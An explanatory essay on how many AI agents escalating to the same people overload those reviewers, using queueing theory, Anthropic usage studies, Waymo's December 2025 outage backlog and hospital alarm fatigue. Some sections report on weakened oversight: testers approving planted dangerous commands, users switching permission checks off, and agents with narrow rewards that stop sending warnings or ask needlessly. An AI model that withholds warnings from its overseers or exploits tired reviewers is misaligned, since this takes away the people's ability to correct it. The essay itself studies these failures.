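# Escalation as a shared scarce resource across many AI agents

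## What escalation is and why the attention behind it is scarce

An AI agent escalates when it passes a decision, a question or a warning to a person. An agent here means an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited supervision, such as repairing a fault in a company's software, reconciling a month of invoices or watching a mailbox overnight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent more loosely, as any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. Under either definition, an agent can work alone for an hour and then find that it lacks a fact or authority it needs, or come across something a person ought to know. It can then guess, carry on regardless or escalate. Its escalation policy is the rule it uses to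 choose.

The reviewer is the person who answers an escalation, such as the engineer who launched the agent or whoever is on duty in a security team. A fleet is all the agents whose escalations go to the same person or group, even if nothing else connects them. For example, ten agents from different vendors that work on unrelated tasks and cannot message each other are one fleet if they all send their questions to the same accountant, because any time the accountant gives to one agent is unavailable to the other nine.

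Capacity is the number of escalations that the reviewers can handle properly in a given time. Someone who clicks "approve" forty times in a minute has not properly handled forty escalations. Load is the rate at which escalations arrive, divided by capacity. If each of the ten agents escalates three times an hour and the accountant can properly handle twenty cases an hour, the load is 30/20, or 1.5. Unanswered cases pile up for as long as the load stays above 1, and long delays can begin at loads well below 1.

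Every agent in a fleet draws on the same supply of human attention when it escalates. Judged one agent at a time, a cautious escalation policy seems to have almost no downside, because asking takes only a moment of someone's day, while a mistake might take down a service or send money to the wrong account. How much of the shared attention a request uses depends on what the agent is asking for.

### Permission, missing information and warnings

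An agent stops to request permission when its planned next step is risky or exceeds its authority. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. If an agent wants to delete a database table that looks unused, the reviewer can read the command in a few seconds but needs longer to judge it, because they have to know, or find out, whether anything else depends on the table. The agent can't take that step while it waits, and a colleague may change the database before the approval arrives. Permission requests also tend to be numerous and mostly harmless, so people start to read them less carefully, which is known as approval fatigue.

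An agent that asks for missing information has the authority to proceed but does not know enough to do so well. For example, an agent asked to book travel for "the Berlin meeting" may find two Berlin meetings in the calendar. The reviewer may know the answer at once or may have to ask someone else, in which case one agent's question takes up two people's attention. How much the agent loses by waiting depends on how much of the task needs the answer. It can arrange the rest of the trip if only the hotel depends on it, but if everything does, the agent must stop or guess, and a wrong guess means redoing the work.

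A warning is different because the agent may not need a reply. Suppose an agent paying invoices notices that a supplier's bank details changed the day before a large transfer, and reports it. The agent could carry on with its task, but the company making the transfer could lose the money if the response is slow. Warnings are also the hardest escalations for a reviewer to plan time for, because the reviewer has to find out whether each one is true, and a false alarm can take as long to investigate as a real fraud. Agents already do this kind of work. In one cluster of activity that Anthropic found in its customers' traffic, agents monitored email and alerted operators to urgent business messages.

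Every escalation interrupts the reviewer, who then has to regain the context (what the agent was working on, what it has tried, and why it stopped) before deciding. If the decision takes thirty seconds and regaining the context takes four minutes, an escalation that looks like half a minute's work takes nine times that long. A well-written summary from the agent can shorten the time spent regaining context, but it does little about the interruption, and a reviewer who moves between unrelated tasks has to rebuild the context nearly every time.

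### How often agents stop to ask

For the February study, Anthropic took 500,000 completed turns from interactive Claude Code sessions and had Claude classify the reasons it had stopped itself. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, because the request was vague or incomplete in 13%, because it lacked credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. These figures cover stops the model chose to make, and probably exclude the prompts that the product's settings impose on individual commands. None of these five common reasons is a warning, though the list is not exhaustive. If warnings are as rare as this suggests, reviewers have to pick them out from a far larger number of ordinary questions.

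On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Nearly all of these sessions concern software, where a person can check a result by running it. An agent's question about a contract or a diagnosis may well take longer to answer.

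A reviewer's workload depends on the total number of interventions, which can rise even when each session needs fewer. In the same data, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But people will run more agents when each one needs less help. Someone who ran ten sessions a day at the old rate intervened 54 times, and at the new rate they would exceed that total with seventeen sessions.

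Users already seem to ration their attention. New users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share is above 40%. Over a similar span, they go from interrupting 5% of turns to about 9%. They watch for trouble instead of approving each step. Similarly, among businesses that build their own products on Claude, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. Anthropic's explanation is partly that approving every step becomes less feasible as the steps multiply.

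### A company that ran short of attention

The most direct evidence of a shortage comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which used employment records, logs of AI use, surveys, calendars and interviews with 17 employees. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for what the company's agents produce.

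By August 2026, interactive agents were reportedly working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study's methods, agent hours include only sessions that an employee started and directed, along with the helper agents those sessions launched, and exclude any wait longer than thirty minutes. Human hours are headcount times forty hours a week. An employee who spent the whole week attending to agents would therefore have ten minutes for each hour of agent work, or a little over three minutes in research. Agent hours overtook human hours only in the spring of 2026, in March according to one press account and in May according to another.

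Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person's input. The title is one employee's description of the job.

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute, and found that even for non-technical staff it would take half the working week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, an essay by Hochstein (2026), a writer on software and complex systems, reports the figures by department. A week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Most of this text is presumably working material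 that nobody needs to see, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many escalations there were. But it does show that people can't oversee agents by reading everything they write, so someone or something must select what reaches a person.

Employees responded by building tools to do the selecting. The study's term for this is meta-work, which covers writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing on their behalf, and setting up dashboards to monitor them. Over about a year, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of what people used Claude for. Some accounts of the study present the 22% as a share of employees' working time, but Park describes an automated classifier that read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats with Claude and judged which of them concerned meta-work. Survey evidence also suggests a shift toward meta-work. When staff were asked an open question about how AI had changed their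 days, a fifth of the answers described a role "shifting from actually doing work to managing Claudes", according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length. One meta-work project that Hochstein mentions was an agent for triaging other agents' requests.

These numbers are open to question because they come from one company's internal records, the raw data are not public, and the company sells the agents in question. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the *Guardian* that the study reads as if written "from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares", and pointed out that no outside auditor had assessed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises the article. Anthropic is also an extreme case because it rebuilt its routines around AI earlier and more thoroughly than most employers. Anthropic's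 later *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around the technology. That makes it less likely that Anthropic's experience is an isolated case, but interviews cannot confirm how long agents wait.

The 80% needs the most careful interpretation, because an open session also waits when its owner is in a meeting, asleep or at home for the weekend. Some unknown part of the figure may reflect these absences rather than competition for the owner's attention. Hochstein raises a deeper doubt, that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent isn't paid a salary, and if the waiting sessions held minor jobs while people worked on better things, sensible priorities would produce a lot of waiting. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed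 AI Research Institute, called the talk of a bottleneck "such a strange way to put it", and calling it a bottleneck does presuppose that the goal is to maximise agent output.

These objections weaken the claim that the waiting was harmful, but they have much less effect on the claim that attention was scarce. The reading estimate is calculated from the volume of text, and it has a wide margin. If nine tenths of what the engineers' agents wrote never needed a reader, the remaining tenth would still take 42 hours a week to read. The study does not measure how long one agent's question held up another's, or whether anything urgent went unanswered as a result. The only evidence of such congestion is testimony. One engineer, whom Hochstein quotes from the study, compared the agents to small children, one of whom announces, "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency", in the same tone as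 another who has cut a finger and is bleeding.

A reviewer with a dozen messages waiting often can't tell which ones matter without opening them, and opening them takes up the reviewer's limited attention. Which agent should get the reviewer's next minute, and who decides: the agent that asks, the person who answers, or whoever set up the fleet?

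## Why reasonable individual choices overload reviewers

An agent with its own reviewer can decide whether to escalate by weighing the loss it expects to avoid against the time and attention that asking takes. Suppose it has to choose between two file formats, has a 50% chance of guessing wrong, and would waste three hours of work if it did. If the reviewer knows the right format, asking saves an hour and a half on average. Leaving aside the value of the reviewer's time, the agent should ask whenever it can get the answer in less time than that.

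The rule goes wrong when other agents share the reviewer. Each question then delays those behind it, and the agent that sent it does not bear that delay. This congestion delay is small while the reviewer has time to spare, but under heavy load it can be many times the sender's own wait.

### One reviewer and a growing fleet

Take a reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour, or one every three minutes on average, and agents that each escalate once every two hours on average. Questions arrive at random and independently of one another. Handling times are random too, with many short cases and a few long ones, and the reviewer answers in order of arrival. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue. The average time from asking to answer is

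time to an answer = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both rates are per hour and arrivals are below capacity. Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, use the same formula for computing jobs that wait at a server.

| Agents | Questions per hour | Load | Time to an answer | Delay that one more question causes the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
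| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 30 | 15 | 0.75 | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 36 | 18 | 0.9 | 30 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| 39 | 19.5 | 0.975 | 2 hours | 78 hours |

Going from 20 agents to 36 raises the time to an answer from six minutes to thirty, and with 39 agents it reaches two hours. With 40, questions arrive on average as fast as the reviewer can answer them, and the average wait grows without limit. Yet with 36 agents the reviewer is idle for a tenth of the day, which a manager looking only at how busy the reviewer is would see as spare capacity. That idle time doesn't prevent delays, because the reviewer can't use a quiet ten minutes at nine o'clock to answer a burst of questions that arrives at eleven.

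The last column of the table is derived from the total time that agents spend waiting in each hour. This total is arrivals multiplied by the time to an answer, or arrivals / (capacity − arrivals). With 36 agents it is 18 × 0.5, or nine hours of waiting per hour, which also means that nine questions are open at a typical moment. If arrivals rise slightly, the total grows by capacity / (capacity − arrivals)² for each extra question, which here is 20 / 2², or five hours. The agent that sent the question waits half an hour, and the other agents wait a combined 4.5 hours. A question that takes three minutes to review can add this much waiting because it delays every question behind it and every question that arrives before the reviewer next clears the queue, which takes a long time at a load of 0.9.

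The agent choosing a file format would still ask, because asking saves it an expected hour and a half of work and takes only half an hour of waiting. The agent gains an hour, but the fleet as a whole loses three and a half hours.

The figures depend on the assumptions. If every case took exactly three minutes, 36 agents would wait about 16 minutes for an answer instead of 30. The formula also assumes that agents keep working and raising new questions while their earlier ones are open. That suits warnings and side questions, but an agent that needs permission for its next step may have to stop, and it raises no new questions while it waits. If 39 agents stopped at every question, they would wait only about 15 minutes for each answer. Overload would then leave agents idle instead of making the queue grow indefinitely. With 80 agents, the wait would reach two hours and each agent would be idle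 half the time.

### Attention as a commons

The economist H. Scott Gordon explained this problem in fisheries in 1954. Fishermen tend to earn little from grounds that anyone may fish, because boats keep joining as long as the average boat covers its costs, even though each one reduces the catch of the rest. Entry stops only when the profit the ground could have yielded is gone.

The same thing can happen to a reviewer's time. Suppose 60 agents would together ask 30 questions an hour if answers were instant, and each answer saves the agent two hours of work. Agents that know the average wait, but not the current length of the queue, will keep asking until the average wait reaches two hours, which happens at 19.5 questions an hour. The agents then spend as much time waiting as the answers save, so the fleet gains nothing from having a reviewer. If they asked about one-seventh fewer questions,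 or 16.8 an hour, they would get answers in 19 minutes and save a net 28 hours or so of agent time every hour.

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in 1968 as "the tragedy of the commons". In his example, a herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps the whole gain but suffers only part of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman adds animals until the pasture fails. Hardin thought that only private ownership or coercion could prevent this. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected that he had described a pasture without rules, and that real commons often have them. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) documents Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation systems that their users had managed for centuries, with monitoring, limits on use, and penalties that started small and grew for repeat offenders.

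Ostrom's objection applies to fleets of agents, though some fleets are easier to govern than others. A company that runs all the agents can rewrite every escalation policy in an afternoon, faster than any village could change how its herdsmen behave. Agents from different vendors that share one accountant are harder to govern. Unlike Ostrom's villagers, who could see one another's cattle, these agents usually can't see one another's questions, and there may be nobody with the authority to set a limit for all of them.

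A queue also differs from a pasture because nothing has to grow back. Once questions stop arriving, the reviewer clears the backlog and the next agent gets a prompt answer. The reviewer's care is more like grass, since heavy use can wear it down and rest can restore it. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) analyses a renewable resource that one responsible population helps to restore while several greedy ones draw it down. The resource shrinks as the number of greedy populations grows, but under some conditions it survives however many there are. This is because each greedy decision-maker's payoff is its extraction rate times the remaining level of the resource, which gives it some reason not to destroy the resource. In other outcomes, the resource collapses and no single decision-maker can rescue it, because the others already take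 more than the responsible population can restore. One restrained agent in a fleet with a load of 1.5 is in a similar position. The model is purely mathematical and does not establish how quickly a reviewer's care wears out.

### Naor's toll on joining a queue

A tax on each boat can correct overfishing. Naor (1969) worked out the equivalent for a queue in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*. In the model, each arrival sees how long the line is and decides whether to join or leave. People who consider only their own wait join lines that are already too long for the good of the group, and a toll of the right size makes them stop joining at the length that is best for the group.

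Under Naor's method, an agent in the fleet of 60 that gains two hours from an answer will join the line with as many as 39 cases ahead of it, because at three minutes each it still breaks even. The best limit for the fleet as a whole is four cases ahead. Under the selfish limit, the reviewer answers about 20 questions an hour, and each answer arrives after nearly two hours. Under the fleet's limit, the reviewer answers about 19 an hour, and each arrives after 11 minutes. Roughly the same number of questions go unanswered either way, because one person can't answer 30 an hour. To bring selfish agents down to the lower limit, the toll would have to equal just under an hour and three quarters of waiting.

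Yechiali's *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* (1971) extended the result to a wider range of arrival patterns. ("Balking" means declining to join a line.) The best rule for an individual and the best rule for the whole community again each set a maximum line length for joining. Individuals who follow their own interest do not generally serve the community's, but a toll can correct the difference.

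When a fleet has several reviewers, agents may choose whom to ask as well as whether to ask, which creates a related problem. In Kishor and Niyogi's model, users each split a fixed amount of work among servers of different speeds to minimise their own response times. They overload the fast servers and use as many servers as a central planner would, or fewer. In the worst cases, there is no limit to how many times longer the resulting delay can be than the planner's. A penalty on overloaded servers shifts work to the slower ones and, under stated conditions, cuts the total delay. By analogy, agents that all want the most knowledgeable engineer can overload that person while a competent colleague has time to spare. The result doesn't apply to questions an agent could leave unasked, because the model's users must send all their work somewhere.

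Such a toll can be a number, with no money involved, that each agent subtracts from the expected benefit of asking before it decides whether to ask. The number may differ for each pair of agents, depending on who delays whom. Haviv and Oz (2015), in *Regulating an observable M/M/1 queue*, review existing ways to regulate Naor's queue and propose new ones that involve no transfer of money. One well-known idea is to serve the newest arrival first. The person at the back then delays nobody by staying, so their private decision about when to give up is also the right one for the group. This rule would be odd for a reviewer's inbox, since the agent that had waited longest would always go last.

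### Missing information and narrow rewards

Agents can overload a reviewer because they lack information about the load or because they are rewarded only for their own tasks. We can separate these causes in the 60-agent fleet. If agents see the queue but count only their own wait, they save the fleet about two hours of work per hour. If they can't see the queue but know how many agents share the reviewer and count everyone's delay, they save about 28 hours. If they see the queue and count everyone's delay, they save between 34 and 35.

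Showing the queue length to agents with narrow rewards helps very little in this example, because they hold back only when the queue is so long that joining no longer benefits them. To reduce the overload further, someone would have to change the reward or impose a toll or a limit.

Well-meaning agents can do even worse when they lack information. An agent that would give way to a more important case has no reason to hold back if it doesn't know that 59 others share its reviewer. If all 60 reason like this, they send 30 questions an hour to someone who can answer 20, and after an eight-hour day 80 questions are still open. This can happen even when one company owns the fleet, wants the best result for all of it, and has no agents with rival interests, because each agent follows a policy written or trained with one agent in mind.

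Agents are more likely to have narrow rewards when they work for different people. Two departments that share a lawyer may each tell their agents to check anything doubtful, because each department bears the consequences of its own mistakes but pays for only part of the lawyer's time. Training can have the same effect inside one company if it scores each agent only on whether its own task succeeds and ignores how long other agents wait.

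### Agents that stop asking

Long waits can also make agents escalate too little. An agent that expects the reviewer's answer to come too late will guess, carry on or drop the matter. This is harmful because the questions agents stop asking are the ones whose answers lose value with delay, which aren't necessarily the least important.

Suppose the wait is two hours. One agent wants to know which of two chart styles a manager prefers. It has other work to do in the meantime, so it asks. Another agent notices that a payment is due to leave for a suspicious account in twenty minutes. An answer in two hours is useless to it, so if it looks only at the expected benefit of asking, it doesn't ask. The queue fills up with questions that can wait, and the urgent case never enters it. (Urgent cases that do enter and then get stuck are a problem for triage.)

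Agents rewarded only for their own tasks will ask too many questions that help with those tasks and send too few warnings that help others, because sending a warning may do nothing for the agent's own task. A uniform penalty on escalation would reduce the questions but also reduce the warnings even further. The penalty has to reflect who benefits from an escalation as well as who waits because of it.

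Reviewers may also find it hard to notice that agents have stopped asking for help, because the queue looks just as short when agents have nothing to ask. Agents that learn from experience may learn during one bad week that nobody answers, then stay quiet after the load has fallen because they no longer ask and so can't discover that answers are quick again. This is a deduction from how the decision rule works, and measuring how common it is would require records of problems that agents noticed but did not report.

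### How many agents one person can run

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich tried to quantify this limit as fan-out, the number of robots one operator can run. Fan-out is the time a robot can work acceptably without attention, divided by the time the operator needs to spend on it at each visit, plus one for the robot the operator is attending to. If each agent works for two hours between questions that take three minutes to answer, one operator can run 120/3 + 1, or 41, agents.

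One person could serve that many agents if they took perfectly regular turns. With random timing, 41 agents that stop at every question would wait about 17 minutes for each answer. Mary Cummings and others who studied operators of uncrewed aircraft later corrected the measure by adding two kinds of waiting to the time each visit takes: the time a vehicle waits while the operator is busy with another one, and the time it waits before the operator notices it needs help. Both corrections lower the number of vehicles one person can be expected to run.

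Recent figures for AI agents vary widely. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, advises programmers to run only as many agents as they can properly review, which he puts in the low single digits for most people. This is a practitioner's opinion, not backed by data, but the fan-out formula makes it plausible. If an agent writes code for twenty minutes and a person needs ten minutes to review the result, the fan-out is three.

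Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is at the other end of the range. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer requests for information rather than watch the cars, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice. Outsiders can't work out each assistant's workload from this ratio without knowing how often assistants step in. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven self-driving companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's questions about their remote staff, but none disclosed that figure.

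Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated software teams that combine developers with AI agents, and included a queue of escalations. The simulation runs in weekly steps for two years, and a search program looks for the cheapest team that can keep up with the work. Herbold assumed that supervising each agent takes two and a half hours of a developer's week, because no direct measurements existed. At that rate, supervision alone fills a full-time developer's week at about 16 agents, or up to 27 if good documentation makes supervision easier.

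Escalations also take up developers' time. The simulation assumes that agents escalate 1% to 3% of the items they complete, based on records of real coding sessions, and that each escalation takes a developer one to four hours. In Herbold's middle case of 2% and two hours, an agent implementing features at its full speed of 178 a week would need about seven hours of help. Supervising roughly four such agents and handling their escalations would fill a developer's week. Most of the simulated projects don't produce enough work to keep agents that busy, but at 1,000 new features a week, the escalations from features alone would occupy one developer full time.

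Herbold's model also includes a feedback loop. Unanswered escalations count as debt, which slows the agents down and makes each completed item more likely to need another escalation. In the harshest setting, escalations per item rise by up to 40%, while the agents' maximum speed falls to 60% of normal. If the agents had speed to spare, they still complete the same work and the reviewers receive more escalations. If they were already working at full speed, the slowdown outweighs the higher rate, and reviewers receive only 84% as many escalations as before (1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84). Overload then mainly reduces the team's output. Herbold reports costs and team structures but gives no separate results for queue length. The search program plans each team as a whole, so the simulation also doesn't show what happens when each agent or developer decides independently.

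### When every agent asks at once

All the waiting times so far assume that questions arrive independently, so one agent asking a question doesn't make another more likely to ask. Copies of one model can easily break that assumption. They have the same training and often the same instructions, so they tend to escalate the same unclear inputs. If an expired password, a confusing new policy or a failed service affects the whole fleet, dozens of questions can arrive within minutes.

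Suppose all 36 agents in the earlier example ask a question at the same moment. The reviewer needs an hour and 48 minutes to answer them all if nothing else arrives. If the usual 18 questions an hour keep coming, the backlog shrinks by only two questions an hour and takes about 18 hours to clear. If all the agents in a fleet of 20 ask at once, only ten more questions arrive each hour, and the reviewer catches up in two hours. Either event would barely change a monthly average.

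Such bursts grow in proportion to the number of agents, whereas fluctuations in independent questions partly even out as a fleet grows. A company that staffed for the largest burst would pay people to sit idle on nearly every other day. But 36 copies of the same question may need only one answer, provided somebody recognises that they are the same.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and it stays stopped until someone answers.

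Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that traffic signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable problems with them for several hours. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer than normal. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 PM, the company suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

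The filing counts 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to continue without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that not all of them happened at dark signals, since the count may include stops caused by traffic or other drivers. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both describe more than 1,500 stalled or confused robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the outage zone, which means some stopped more than once.

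The rule behind the requests made sense when Waymo introduced it. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days of the outage, says that Waymo set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fleet had since outgrown them. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they also sent what the company called a "concentrated spike" of requests, and a backlog formed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

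One company owned the cars, wrote their rule and organised the remote assistance, so conflicting rewards can't explain the backlog. Each car requested confirmation much as it would have if no other car had needed help, and hundreds of cars had the same reason to do so on the same evening. The stalled cars also added to the congestion, which Waymo listed as one of the causes of stops, so they may have made the problem worse for one another.

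The overload spread to a telephone line that Waymo keeps for emergency services. The director of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March that the department called the line 31 times during the outage and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at that hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed answers on the emergency line. SFCTA also reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. In at least two cases, emergency workers moved a car themselves.

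Much of this account comes from Waymo, which has not published how many requests the cars sent or how long the answers took, so outsiders cannot calculate the load or compare it with the formula. The cars also differ from office agents because a car waiting for an answer can physically block other traffic. Even so, the company's explanation includes a cautious rule for each vehicle, a shared group of people to answer requests, and a single event that made many vehicles unsure at once.

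At the hearing, city supervisors pressed Waymo to expand its staff. The company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, and its other changes aim to reduce the number of requests from cars. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that the cars there have an explanation for the dark signals. The cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Waymo's Chinmay Jain said in remarks quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Staff make one decision about the outage and send it to every car, instead of confirming the same thing at each intersection.

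## How review gets worse as requests pile up

When requests pile up, agents wait longer, and approval fatigue can also make reviewers' decisions worse. An approval looks the same in the log whether the reviewer thought about the request for ten minutes or never read it. Because approving without reading is fast, it keeps waiting times short even as the quality of review falls.

Within a fleet, each agent's requests tire the reviewer and so worsen the review that other agents get, just as they lengthen the other agents' wait. Ten agents that each send five prompts in an afternoon burden a reviewer as much as one agent that sends fifty, but none of the ten has any reason to think it has asked too often. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across several organisations, calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long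 before reviewers miss any particular failure.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a trial with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

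The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers had approved 800 of those 937 and refused the other 137. They refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so 110 got past both. Having the testers also review what auto mode allowed would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, though people who saw fewer prompts might have caught more.

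Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. They may have been used to clicking "approve" in their ordinary work, or felt safe in an environment where they had nothing to lose. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would help to rule this out, but Anthropic does not report whether it did so.

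People protecting their own database probably read more carefully than paid testers, though testers who know they are being evaluated may also try harder. Anthropic makes the product and published the trial to justify changing its default settings. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the automated check each refused, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test on its employees' real traffic, Anthropic found that the automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the check is "arguably a regression". The August trial is consistent with that concession, but it indicates that few people review this carefully.

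Some evidence from real projects is consistent with this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

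### Volume, rarity or poor prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. Users' responses to plans are more informative. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently still willing to refuse an agent, even though they approve nearly every command.

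The two kinds of request differ in several ways. A session contains many permission prompts and few plans, so volume alone could explain the gap. Dangerous commands are rare, but plans are often partly wrong or not what the user wanted. A plan also describes the work in ordinary language at a natural pause, while a permission prompt interrupts the user mid-project with a line of code and may not make the code's consequences clear.

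Rarity alone can make people miss things. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images, similar to luggage scans, for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In Anthropic's trial, every tester saw exactly one dangerous command, but the more harmless prompts a tester had already seen, the more evidence they had that danger was rare. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of volume from the effect of learning that danger is rare. An experiment could do so by varying the number of prompts while keeping the dangerous share constant, and by showing some testers the same commands with a plain statement of what each would destroy.

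The remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is the number of requests, cutting any of them will help. If the problem is that dangerous requests are rare, cutting only harmless ones will help, because the dangerous ones become a larger share of what remains. If the problem is the prompts, a reviewer could miss the danger even in the first request of the day. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, gives some support to the last explanation. Based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, it concludes that people can intervene effectively only if they know what a system can and can't do, can observe its actions and have real control over it. Without those conditions, an approval prompt gives only the appearance of supervision. The paper also points out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, since people grow complacent when things usually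 go well.

Some users respond to frequent permission requests by turning them off. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. In most cases the rule covered a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely. Requiring approval too often can therefore protect users less than requiring it rarely, because people remove the checks.

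### Alarms in hospitals and security teams

Hospitals had this problem decades before AI agents existed. Adult intensive care units produce about 820 device alarms per patient per day, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, and more than 80% of alarms require no clinical action. Nurses respond by ignoring alarms or turning them off. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related patient deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made safer alarm systems a national patient safety goal for 2014.

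Staff slow down more for some requests than for others. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms in three Swedish hospitals, which came to one every thirty seconds in the two busier ones. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132. An extra hundred alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than one second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. So people under pressure can still respond quickly to urgent cases if those cases are marked as urgent. These figures are response times, though, and don't show how carefully staff responded.

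Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the causes of alert fatigue. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years, during which the records system issued more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due. Clinicians with more patients or more appointments were no less likely to accept a reminder. But the likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per appointment. It also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

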